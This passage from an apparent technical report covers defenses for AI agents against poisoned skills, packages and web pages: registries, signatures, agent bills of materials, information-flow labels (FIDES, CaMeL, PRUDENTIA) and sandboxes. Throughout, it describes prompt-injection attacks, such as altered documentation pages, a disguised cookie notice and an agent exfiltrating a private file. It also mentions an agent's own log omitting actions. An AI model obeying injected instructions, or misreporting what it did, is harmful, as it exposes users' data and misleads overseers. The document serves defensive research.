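The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, checks publishers' identities. It lists MCP servers and where to get them but doesn't host the programs. A publisher must log in to GitHub as alice to use a name beginning with "io.github.alice", and must prove control of example.com to use one beginning with "com.example". If the listing points to an npm or PyPI package, the package must contain the server's registered name, so a stranger can't claim someone else's package.

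The registry requires these checks for every server it lists, but users can add a server to their harness without using the registry. The checks also don't establish that a server is safe. When a listing gives only the address of a remote server, the user has no program to verify.

The *ARD Specification*, a protocol for finding skills, MCP servers and agents, has its own rules for tying an entry to its publisher. Pautsch and colleagues built a prototype registry for whole agents and propose that it require signed descriptions, verified names and attestations. They also suggest borrowing an idea from SLSA, in which a trusted organization checks several attestations and publishes one signed summary. This could suit agents well because a harness would need to check only the summary, but users would then depend on the organization's judgment. Pautsch and colleagues say researchers still need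 to test whether defenses built for people choosing packages work when agents choose instead.

### Web pages and their authors

Agents also read web pages. Almost none of these carry an attestation, but most are served over an encrypted connection. This requires a certificate, which a site gets by proving that it controls its domain. A harness that connects to github.com can therefore be confident that the text came from GitHub and that nobody altered it on the way.

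The certificate doesn't identify who wrote the text. The issue that probably compromised Cline's agent would have arrived through the same secure connection as any other GitHub issue. AIR could get a valid certificate for its imitation documentation site because it owned the address. A site may display an account name beside each comment, but the harness has to rely on the site to report the name correctly and keep the name attached to the text when passing it to the model.

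Email has a similar limit. Many mail services sign outgoing messages with DKIM, which lets the recipient confirm the domain that signed a message. If that domain is gmail.com, anyone with a Gmail account could have written the message.

C2PA, a standard backed by camera makers, software companies and news organizations, identifies more than a domain but covers little of what agents read. It attaches to a file a signed record of its history, such as which camera took a photograph and which programs edited it. People use it mainly for pictures, video and audio, and many websites remove the record when someone uploads a file. Signed HTTP Exchanges let a website sign a page so that another server can deliver it, but the signature identifies only the domain, and Firefox and Safari don't support the format.

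### Signatures along the charting chain

In the charting example, each of the five items would need its own evidence of origin:

| Item | What a harness could verify today | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. SKILL.md | Which account signed it, if the author signs skills | Whether the author is honest or careful |
| 2. Bundled reference file | The same, if the signature covers the whole folder | Whether the advice in it is safe |
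| 3. Vendor's documentation page | Which domain sent it | Who wrote it, and whether it has changed since the author linked to it |
| 4. Package | Its repository, commit and workflow, if it has an attestation | Whether the maintainers intended the release |
| 5. The package's dependency | The same, if it has its own attestation | Whether its maintainers deserve any trust |

A signature on SKILL.md can't make up for the missing evidence about item 3. The author signs a hash of the file's text with a private key, and that text includes the address of the vendor's page but not the page's content. Verification fails if someone changes even one letter of the address, but it still succeeds if the vendor rewrites the whole page. AIR's skill could therefore have kept a valid signature throughout the experiment.

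The author could extend the signature to the page by including the page's hash in SKILL.md. A harness that checks both the signature and the hash will then reject any other text. This amounts to a signed pin, so the check also fails whenever the vendor makes a harmless correction.

An author who wants to allow corrections could instead record whose signature the page must carry. The harness would accept any version signed by the vendor, so the vendor could still update the page. If an attacker broke into the web server but couldn't sign as the vendor, the harness would reject the altered page. This would require vendors to sign their documentation, which hardly any do.

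For the package, an author can already come close to this. The author could specify in SKILL.md that the package must come from a particular repository and release workflow, and a harness could check the package's attestation against that requirement before installing it. In Jøsang's terms, this would turn referral trust into a rule that software can enforce. The rule would block an imitation package even if an attacker had rewritten the vendor's page to recommend it. It would not have blocked the malicious TanStack releases, which came from the right repository and workflow.

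## Bills of materials for what an agent used

Pins and signatures help a harness decide whether to accept something before an agent uses it. Some harmful material will still get through, and people then need to find out quickly whether it reached them. For ordinary software, they can search a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory of a program's components and how they are related.

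### What an entry holds

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the agency published in July with the NSA, the FBI and partners in other countries, sets out the information each entry should contain. In the charting example, the entry for the package that the vendor's page recommends might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | example-charts |
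| Version | 4.2.0 |
| Producer | The project's maintainers |
| Identifier for looking it up in databases | pkg:npm/example-charts@4.2.0 |
| Content hash | The hash, and the method that produced it |
| License | MIT |
| Dependencies | example-shapes 1.7.3 |

The dependency has its own entry, so a program can follow the relations as a graph. The inventory also lists its author, the tool that made it, the date, and whether the author made it before, during or after the build. Authors should mark any missing value as either unknown or withheld.

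Two formats are in wide use. SPDX began as a way to record software licenses and is now an ISO standard. CycloneDX came from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, and is a standard of the industry body Ecma.

SBOMs are most useful after a component turns out to be bad. In March 2026, a company with SBOMs for all its programs could have searched them for the two malicious versions of axios, then traced the dependencies back to every program that included one. A company without SBOMs would have had to inspect each program. According to CISA, people should also be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect them if their SBOM doesn't list the flawed component, but this is only safe if the list is complete.

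A known flaw in a listed component doesn't always put the product at risk. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that attackers can't exploit about 95% of these flaws, because of how the finished product uses the components. Suppliers can publish advisories that say which products are at risk. But a malicious package can do damage just by being installed.

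### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include most software sold in the EU, to put a software bill of materials (SBOM) in their technical documentation. The SBOM need only cover direct dependencies. Most of the Act's obligations apply from December 2027. CISA also asks for transitive dependencies, however deep, but its guidelines create no new requirements.

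The US government has moved away from mandates. Under the White House's January memo *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), federal agencies may but need not write contracts that require a supplier to provide an SBOM on request. For cloud platforms, the memo advises agencies that use such a contract to ask for an SBOM of the system as it is running. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* notes that agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their own software and hardware.

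In May 2026 the G7 countries' cybersecurity group adopted a list of minimum elements for AI systems. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes the list as voluntary in its summary, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the list to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). None of these documents requires anyone to record which pages an agent read.

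### How accurate the inventories are

Recent studies don't support CISA's claim that tools have improved so much since 2021 that people can now expect SBOM data to be accurate. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) examined 55,444 SBOMs that six tools made for 3,287 repositories. Agreement between tools about which packages a project contained was as low as 7.84% to 12.77%, depending on the language. Results also differed between versions of the same tool, and the tools gave the right license for fewer than 20% of packages.

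SBOM tools can disagree without most of their entries being wrong. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparison of three tools on JavaScript and Rust projects, notes that the standards don't define precisely which dependencies belong in an SBOM, so one tool might include packages that developers use only for testing while another leaves them out. Other differences came from tools failing. When a project had no lockfile, the tools disagreed more or produced an empty SBOM, so the projects with the least control over their dependencies may also get the worst SBOMs.

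Missing versions make it harder to find affected users. If programs' entries list axios without a version, a search for the two malicious versions has to either flag all of those programs or ignore them all. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) found missing versions in the SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically. Microsoft's tool was better at recording versions but listed fewer packages.

*Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes a study in which tools that relied on a project's metadata misread some files, which could let an attacker manipulate the inventory. Signing an SBOM wouldn't help if the list was already wrong.

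### Inventories designed for agents

CISA's guidelines allow an SBOM to omit files that aren't code, although authors may include security-relevant ones such as settings files. An SBOM could therefore meet the guidelines without listing SKILL.md, which may affect an agent's behavior more than any code in the package. Researchers have designed several inventories that cover more of what influences an agent.

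SkillFortify, the program whose lockfile appeared in the section on pinning, can also write a CycloneDX inventory of installed skills. Bhardwaj includes each skill's version, content hash, declared permissions, known problems and dependencies on other skills. If *I* is the set of installed skills and *V* the set of harmful ones, the program finds the others at risk by searching backwards from *V*:

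Affected(I, V) = {s in I but not in V : a path of dependencies leads from s to a member of V}

The inventory also gives each skill a trust score between 0 and 1. By default, provenance and the program's own analysis each count for 30%, and the skill's popularity and security record for 20% each. The program then multiplies the result by the lowest score among the skill's dependencies, so a skill with 0.9 whose weakest dependency has 0.5 ends up with 0.45. The score is the same whether the skill has one such dependency or 79, although the risk grows with the number.

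The score also halves after about 69 days without an update, and a new release ends the decline. An attacker who takes over a neglected skill could therefore raise its score by publishing a malicious update, unless the program's analysis detects the malware.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) proposed an Agent Bill of Materials that covers more than skills. It would list the model, hashes of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the agent's initial memory, its MCP servers and their permissions, and ordinary software packages. Chu published a file format and a program that checks whether an inventory follows it, but no tool that generates inventories. Outsiders can't compute a hash of a closed model, so users would have to rely on the provider to certify which version it was running. The memory hash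 wouldn't reveal anything harmful that the agent stored after it started.

Recording an MCP server's package and version may also not be enough, because its tool descriptions influence the agent. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) describes an inventory that includes each tool's name, description and inputs. If a server's operator changed a description after users had approved it, such a record could help identify who received the new text.

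The inventory in *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) focuses on what a deployed agent is allowed to do. It records which tools and credentials the agent has, how long the agent keeps information in memory, and which actions need a person's approval. Wang and colleagues similarly argue in *AGENTFLOW* that an inventory should show which agents can call which tools and which safeguards protect important actions.

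Dutta and Moharir built a prototype and used it to describe 13 open-source agents. They then made 33 changes to the descriptions, such as removing an approval step, and the prototype detected all of them. This was an easy test, because the prototype only had to compare two versions of a structured file. It wouldn't detect a change to the agent that nobody entered in the file. The prototype also rated how well investigators could reconstruct an incident from each agent's records. Coding agents averaged only 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer questions from retrieved documents averaged 21.0.

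The other inventories mainly describe an agent's setup, but *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu et al., 2026) proposes one for each run. This Skill-BOM would record which skills the harness offered to the model, which ones it loaded, their exact versions, and any related permission decisions. Nobody has built a complete Skill-BOM, though existing harnesses have parts of it. Xia and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex can link a skill to the actions that followed, but the event records they examined don't identify the skill's version. Someone investigating the Paperclip attack couldn't tell from such a record whether a run had loaded the clean files or the altered ones. GitHub's Copilot CLI keeps the text of the skill it loaded, so its record would show which files were used.

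Applying these designs to the charting example shows what each would cover:

| Inventory | What it would list in the charting chain | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| SkillFortify's inventory | The skill | Working program |
| Agent Bill of Materials | Packages already installed before the task | Proposal with a file format and checker |
| AgentRiskBOM | The agent's permission to browse and install packages | Prototype, tested on descriptions of 13 agents |
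| Skill-BOM | The skill and its version in a particular run | Proposal |

None of them has an entry for the vendor's documentation page, although a Skill-BOM could link to other logs that do.

### Why the inventory has to be a log

Developers can make a useful software bill of materials when they build a program, because they have chosen most of its components by then. Some programs load more components while running, and Radanliev and colleagues built a framework that records these too. In tests on data-analysis software, it captured these components better than existing tools. The "agents" in their paper's title are rule-based modules that produce the inventory, not language models whose sources need to be listed.

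A language-model agent chooses many of its sources during the task. Two people can give the same agent the same request on the same afternoon, and it may open different pages for each of them. An inventory made beforehand can list only the places where the agent might go, which for an agent with a search tool is most of the web. To show what the agent actually used, the inventory has to be a log of the run. For each item, the log would need:

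- the run, the computer and the time
- the address the agent requested, and the final address if the site redirected it
- the earlier item that led the agent there
- the text the model received, or its content hash
- for a package or script, the exact version and hash, and whether the agent ran it

The harness should write this log, because a model's own account may leave things out, as Codex's did in NVIDIA's demonstration. The harness also has to log everything the agent fetches, whatever method it uses. If it logs only its own browsing tool, it will miss a page the agent downloads with a shell command.

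Xia and colleagues found a comparable gap in Deep Agents, an open-source harness. A rule protecting a file applied to the harness's file tools, but a shell command could still change the file. Chu cites another study of agents' logs, in which every framework lost at least 30% of the evidence of what caused what.

Keeping the text matters more for web pages than for packages. Registries usually keep old versions of a package, but a site's owner may correct an altered page within minutes of discovering the change. The page may also have looked different to other visitors, so the harness's copy could be the only evidence of what the agent read.

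### Tracing an altered page

Suppose the charting vendor discovers that an attacker altered its documentation page for two days so that it recommended a malicious package. The vendor announces the dates and the package's name. One of its customers has 500 computers that run agents, and the charting skill is installed on 200 of them. If the customer has full logs, it can search backwards from the page. All the numbers here are invented:

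| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs that opened the page during the two days | 60 runs |
| Of those, runs whose saved copy names the malicious package | 48 runs |
| Of those, runs that installed the package | 30 runs |
| Computers on which those 30 runs took place | 22 computers |

The saved copies matter because some of the 60 runs might have received a clean page from a cache. The customer should also search runs from outside the two days for the package's name, in case the vendor has the dates wrong or a harness reused an old copy of the altered page. The customer should check the 18 runs that read the altered page without installing the package too, since the attacker may have added other instructions.

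The customer then needs to find out which credentials the malware could have read on the 22 computers, which files the runs changed, and which later runs used those files. If an agent added the package to a shared project, other employees may have installed it without using an agent. An ordinary SBOM search for the package could find their computers if the inventories are up to date.

If the customer had recorded only skills, the inventory would show nothing wrong, because the charting skill itself hadn't changed. Someone would have to open the skill's reference file and notice the link to the vendor's page before the list of installed skills could narrow the search to 200 computers.

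A record of the skills each run loaded would do better, perhaps narrowing the search to 90 computers that used the charting skill during the two days. But the customer would have to examine all 90 and could still miss some of the 22. If agents on three of the 22 computers had found the page through a web search, without loading the skill, a search by skill would miss them.

### The costs of keeping full logs

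An inventory records what happened but doesn't prevent it. In this example, all 22 computers had installed the malicious package before anyone searched the logs. A fast search can still limit the damage, because the customer can replace stolen credentials before the attacker has used them all. Malware could alter any logs on the same computer, so the harness should send each entry to a separate system as the run proceeds.

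The customer also has to decide how long to keep the logs. Seven of the nine malicious releases whose detection times appeared in the section on pinning were caught within 30 days. With a 30-day limit, the earliest entries would have been deleted before anyone discovered the other two, the attacks on xz and event-stream. Keeping logs for 90 days would have been enough for all nine, but SolarWinds' customers would have needed records from most of a year.

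Storing text is fairly cheap. If 1,000 employees each start 20 runs a day, and each run reads 50 pages of about 20 kilobytes, that makes a million pages and 20 gigabytes a day. Over 90 days it adds up to 1.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Keeping only addresses and hashes, at about 200 bytes a page, would take 18 gigabytes for the same period. Screenshots and large files would add much more. Xia and colleagues also point to the overhead of collecting records from different parts of a system and linking them.

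Privacy is probably a harder problem. A full log contains everything the agent read, which may include private emails, customer records and passwords. Even a list of web addresses can reveal that an employee is researching an illness or looking for another job. The log also puts all of this in one place, where an attacker could steal it. The tj-actions attacker, for example, used build logs to expose passwords.

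One compromise is to save the full text of public pages but only hashes of private documents and emails, and to restrict who can search them. A hash lets investigators confirm that an agent read one exact document, but it can't help them find slightly different versions of the same attack. It also gives little privacy for short, predictable text. Anyone with the hash of a phone number, for example, can hash possible numbers until one matches.

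## Limiting what retrieved content can make an agent do

Pins and signatures help people decide what to accept, and logs help them trace what went wrong. A harness can also limit the damage from content that nobody has vetted. It can narrow the permissions that pass along a chain, stop untrusted text from determining which sensitive actions the agent takes, or restrict which links the agent follows.

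### Permissions that can only shrink

npm gives every package in an installation the user's full permissions, however deep the package is. Bhardwaj proposes the opposite for skills. Each skill declares which types of resource it needs, such as the file system, the network or the command line, and at what level (none, read, write or admin). When a parent skill hands work to a child skill, the child's permissions must be a subset of the parent's:

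Cap(child) ⊆ Cap(parent)

If every step follows this rule, the last skill in a chain can do no more than the first, so the user has only one set of permissions to consider.

How much this helps depends on how narrow the first set of permissions is. A parent must hold every permission it passes on, so a research skill that delegates to a file-writing skill must be allowed to write files itself. A skill that delegates many kinds of work therefore needs broad permissions, and the rule then prevents very little. Bhardwaj's permissions also cover types of resource, not particular folders or websites. If the charting skill may read files and use the network, a skill it calls could read the user's login keys and send them to a stranger without exceeding its parent's permissions.

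SkillFortify, Bhardwaj's program, checks permissions only before installation. It compares the permissions a skill declares with those its commands, web addresses and code appear to need. It can miss a command that a skill assembles while running, and it doesn't cover what a model might do after reading the skill's instructions. Bhardwaj specifies what a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) would have to guarantee to hold a skill to its declared permissions at run time, but leaves building one to future work.

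### Trust scores that ignore length

SkillFortify's trust scores also pass along chains, but only the lowest score among a skill's dependencies counts. If every skill scores 0.9, the skill at the top of a chain of any length gets 0.81. If the scores were independent probabilities that each skill is sound, a chain of five would score 0.59 and a chain of 80 about 0.0002.

Bhardwaj chose the formula partly to avoid counting a shared dependency twice. Multiplying the score of each distinct dependency once would also avoid that, so double counting doesn't justify using only the lowest score. Multiplying them all might be no better, though, because the scores aren't really probabilities. The paper has no evidence that its formula predicts which skills cause harm. Its tests used ten invented scenarios and confirmed that favorable evidence never lowers a score, which already follows from the formula.

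The weights are also a problem. A skill gets zero for analysis if the program finds critical violations, but full marks for provenance, popularity and security record can still give it a total of 0.7. That puts it in the "community verified" level, which is supposed to mean it passes basic analysis. A company that accepted every skill at this level, as in one of Bhardwaj's examples, would need a separate check to keep this one out. The score also doesn't measure how well an author chooses dependencies, which is what Jøsang calls referral trust. It may help an auditor decide which skills to examine first, but it is a poor basis for automatic approval.

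### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, tracks where data came from instead of scoring its source. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Three rules govern the labels:

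- A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result.
- The agent may take a sensitive action only if the decision to take it rests entirely on trusted data.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

If T means trusted, U means untrusted and ⊔ combines two labels, the first rule gives T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U. A single untrusted input makes the result untrusted, however many trusted inputs are combined with it.

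Suppose an auditor has reviewed the charting skill's whole folder, so the harness labels both of its files as trusted. Everything beyond the folder starts as untrusted:

| Item | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. SKILL.md | Trusted | The auditor reviewed it |
| 2. Bundled reference file | Trusted | The auditor reviewed it |
| 3. Vendor's documentation page | Untrusted | The vendor can change it at any time |
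| 4. Choice of package | Untrusted | It depends on item 3 |
| 5. Choice of dependency | Untrusted | It depends on item 4 |

The decision to install the package combines the user's request with items 1 to 3, so its label is T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U. Installing software is a sensitive action, so the harness blocks a decision with this label or asks the user. It does this whether or not the vendor's page is honest, so the method protects against dishonest pages without having to detect them, but it also hinders legitimate installs.

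The label would also carry over to code that the agent writes. If a harness had labeled the harmful examples in Qu and colleagues' attack as untrusted, any program the agent copied them into would have been labeled untrusted too. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what influences agents, makes the general point that unsafe behavior can come from influence as well as content.

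The third rule can stop some leaks that arise when skills that are harmless alone are combined. Under this rule, the harness would have blocked the debugging skill's attempt to upload the user's backup to a public site, because the backup contained the user's keys, which the public isn't allowed to read.

All of this depends on the starting labels. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages and the descriptions of tools are trustworthy, so their rules don't protect against an MCP server that changes a tool's description after approval. A malicious SKILL.md would also defeat the rules if the harness labeled it as trusted. The harness could label every skill as untrusted, but then the agent couldn't follow a skill's instructions to do anything sensitive.

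### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Labels alone would soon stop most agents from taking sensitive actions. Anything in a model's context may influence its next decision, so reading one untrusted page would block those actions for the rest of the task. FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL, both from 2025, avoid this by hiding untrusted text from the model that makes the plan.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works:

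1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes the whole plan as a short program.
2. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, a second, quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against the security rules.

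Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and write to him. An attacker who posts in the channel may get the quarantined model to return the wrong address, but can't add a step to the plan. A rule that recipients must come from trusted sources would block a message to the wrong address, but it would also block one to Bob's real address, because both addresses came from the same channel.

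FIDES lets the model plan one step at a time. The harness stores untrusted results in variables, and the planning model sees only the variables' names. The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it. If it opens the variable, the model's context becomes untrusted and the harness blocks sensitive actions.

FIDES also offers a compromise, in which a quarantined model reads the text and may only answer yes or no, or choose from a fixed list. In the charting example, the skill's author could list three acceptable packages, and the quarantined model could pick whichever one the vendor's page recommends. An attacker who controlled the page could get the wrong one of the three installed, but could not get any other package installed. The harness would need a rule that allows such limited answers to influence an installation.

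### Protection and lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded with no defense, 21 with FIDES but without its security rules, and none with the rules. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes with the rules, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after checking by hand. Zero therefore means that no attack broke the rules, and an attacker could still do things that the rules allow.

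Defenses that train a model to resist injected instructions, or try to detect them, seem to protect less well against determined attackers than defenses outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that attackers who adapted to the first kind raised their success rate from near zero to over 90%, while a defense outside the model let through 2.6% of adapted attacks. These figures come from separate experiments, and the 2.6% figure covers a single defense.

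The protection is expensive. The table shows how many tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Tasks | No defense | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average success across the four areas fell from 84% with no defense to 50% with FIDES. An ordinary agent under the same rules averaged 42%, so hiding text in variables helped. Part of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o confusing variables or opening them unnecessarily. A better model makes fewer of these mistakes, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES's success on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

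A better model can't complete tasks that the rules are meant to block. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the agent's context untrusted, so the harness blocks the payment. Documentation creates the same problem, because an agent setting up a project reads it to find out what to do next. These defenses therefore reduce an agent's usefulness most in work that involves following chains of references.

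CaMeL has even more trouble with such work, because its planner must write every step before the agent reads the page. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a competing defense, reports that CaMeL completed no tasks on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended tasks. The other defenses also did badly.

### Asking the user less often

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like these make the defenses look worse than they are, because the undefended agent takes sensitive actions without asking, whereas many real products ask the user first. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted how many tasks each agent could finish with no human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every sensitive action finished 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without approval, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their own system, PRUDENTIA,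 which Microsoft researchers built on FIDES, finished 59.1%.

The comparison is fair for people who leave approvals on, but someone who has told the harness to always allow a command gives up much more by switching to FIDES.

PRUDENTIA does better because its planning model is given the rules and can take them into account when planning. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text, which changes the text's label to trusted. If an email lists ten tasks that each need a sensitive action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

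Endorsing a page carries its own risk because the user accepts every instruction in it, including any they overlooked, whereas a user who approves actions individually sees each one. Kao and colleagues' participants, who weren't looking for malicious instructions, noticed none of them. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people will refuse harmful requests, but acknowledge that frequent prompts can lead people to approve without thinking. A harness could reduce the risk of endorsement by letting users endorse one paragraph or command instead of a whole page.

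CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking every path through a plan before the agent calls any tool. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, a security team's agent needs approval to disconnect a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT detects the gap at the start and has the planner fix it. However, it can reject some safe plans, because the way it simplifies loops includes paths the program would never take.

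*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

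An attacker still can't add steps to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. In one attack, Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent followed its plan for closing cookie notices, clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. Rules about tools can't easily prevent this, because a click may close a notice on one screen and delete a file on another.

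### Limits on following links

A harness can also restrict where an agent goes, most simply with a list of allowed domains. If a user of AIR's skill had allowed only Google's documentation site, the agent could not have opened AIR's imitation. But the list must come from someone other than the skill's author, who would include the imitation. A list also can't separate good from bad text on a shared site. The issue that probably compromised Cline's agent was on GitHub, which almost any coding agent needs to reach.

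Asking the user to approve each new domain is more flexible, but the user has to judge an unfamiliar address in the middle of a task. AIR's address contained the product's name, so many people would probably have approved it. The page would also have been harmless when they approved it, because AIR changed it later. And if an agent visits 15 new domains in each of 20 daily tasks, its user would face 300 requests a day.

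The third option is a maximum link depth. Kao and colleagues recommend that agents follow at most one level of documentation links, which they say would substantially reduce attackers' opportunities with little loss of function. Their data give little support for stopping at one. Of the seven harmful actions they tested, five succeeded more often when the instruction was one link away than when it was in the README, and the other two succeeded equally often. Each increase was only one run out of seven, so the results don't show that one link is more dangerous than none. But the limit wouldn't hinder an attacker who can choose where to put an instruction, because agents would still follow the first link.

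A limit does reduce how many people can reach the agent. In the earlier example of pages with ten links each, stopping at one level instead of two excludes 100 of the 111 pages, which protects users from anyone who controls only those pages. Kao and colleagues did not run an agent under the limit, so they did not measure how many ordinary tasks would fail.

Depth is also a poor measure of risk. In the charting example, the vendor's page is at depth 2 because the skill's author put the link in a separate reference file. A one-link limit would block the page, but the author could move the link into SKILL.md to get around the limit without making the page any safer. Counting how often control passes from one party to another would make more sense, since SKILL.md and the reference file have the same author.

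PRUDENTIA's labels allow a more precise limit. In a browser test, Kolluri and colleagues treated clicking and opening an address as sensitive actions, so the agent had to base the decision to do either on trusted data. Opening an address can leak information, because an attacker can persuade an agent to include private data in the address. Under this rule, the charting agent could open the vendor's page, because its address is in a reviewed file, but would need approval to follow a link on that page.

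The test used simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which also needed no approvals. But the users' tasks were only to comment on or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading what strangers have written. Following a setup guide would be a much harder test.

### Why text is harder to confine than code

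These defenses have to work around a basic difference between software packages and text. The machine that runs a package can confine it. When the package tries to open a file, the operating system allows or refuses the request, and nothing the package's author wrote can change that decision. For example, a user can run a charting package in a sandbox that contains one folder and has no network connection.

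The vendor's page influences what the model decides, and the model's tools then use the user's permissions to open a file. The operating system receives the same request whether the user or the page prompted it. The page's text can't be run in a sandbox, because the tools perform the action.

The rule about shrinking permissions is hard to apply to instructions. The harness would need to know which text led to each command in order to apply that text's permissions, but a model draws on everything in its context at once. CaMeL and FIDES avoid the problem by controlling what the planning model reads.

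A harness can still prevent harm by limiting what a model can do, even when retrieved content has misled the model. In Kao and colleagues' tests of other agents, OpenDevin, an open-source coding agent, read a malicious instruction, found the private file and issued the correct command to send it out, but its sandbox blocked outgoing connections. Kao and colleagues attribute the attack's failure to a gap in the agent's capability rather than to its security, since the model had obeyed the instruction. They are right about the model, but the sandbox still kept the user's file from leaving the computer.

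*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes a similar point about an agent that damaged a database. The damage an agent can do depends on which actions it can take, and a warning in its instructions doesn't remove any of them. A warning can still make harmful actions less likely, as it did in OpenHands.

Sandboxes are less useful when the task needs the same ability that an attacker wants. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email, which an attacker can use to send private data in an ordinary-looking message. In such cases, the harness also has to check where the data came from and who may receive it.

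Sandboxes and labels can work together in the charting example. The harness could download the package and its dependency without running them, then install them in a sandbox that holds only a copy of the sales figures and has no credentials or network connection. The agent's charting code would run there too, and only the image would come out. If the sandbox works properly, even a malicious page, package and dependency could not read the user's keys or send the figures anywhere, though they could still produce a false chart.

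### When the agent only reports

An agent can do harm just by giving the user false information. Costa and colleagues point out that a malicious email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary of the user's inbox. FIDES's rules allow this because the attacker hasn't changed which tools the agent uses. By default, the rules also treat the agent's reply to the user as harmless.

The user may then act on a false reply outside the harness and with their own permissions. If the agent falsely reports that the vendor recommends a package, the user may install it by hand. A stricter rule could allow the agent to pass on only trusted content, but the agent could then no longer summarize emails from strangers or answer questions using the web.

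Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing people the labels and origins of data when asking for their approval. A harness could do the same with answers, but almost every answer based on web pages would be labeled untrusted, and users would soon stop noticing the warning. Naming the page behind each claim would be more useful, because users could then check the important claims. The harness could also check some results independently, for example by comparing the totals in a chart with the original spreadsheet, but it has nothing to compare with a claim that appears only on the vendor's page.
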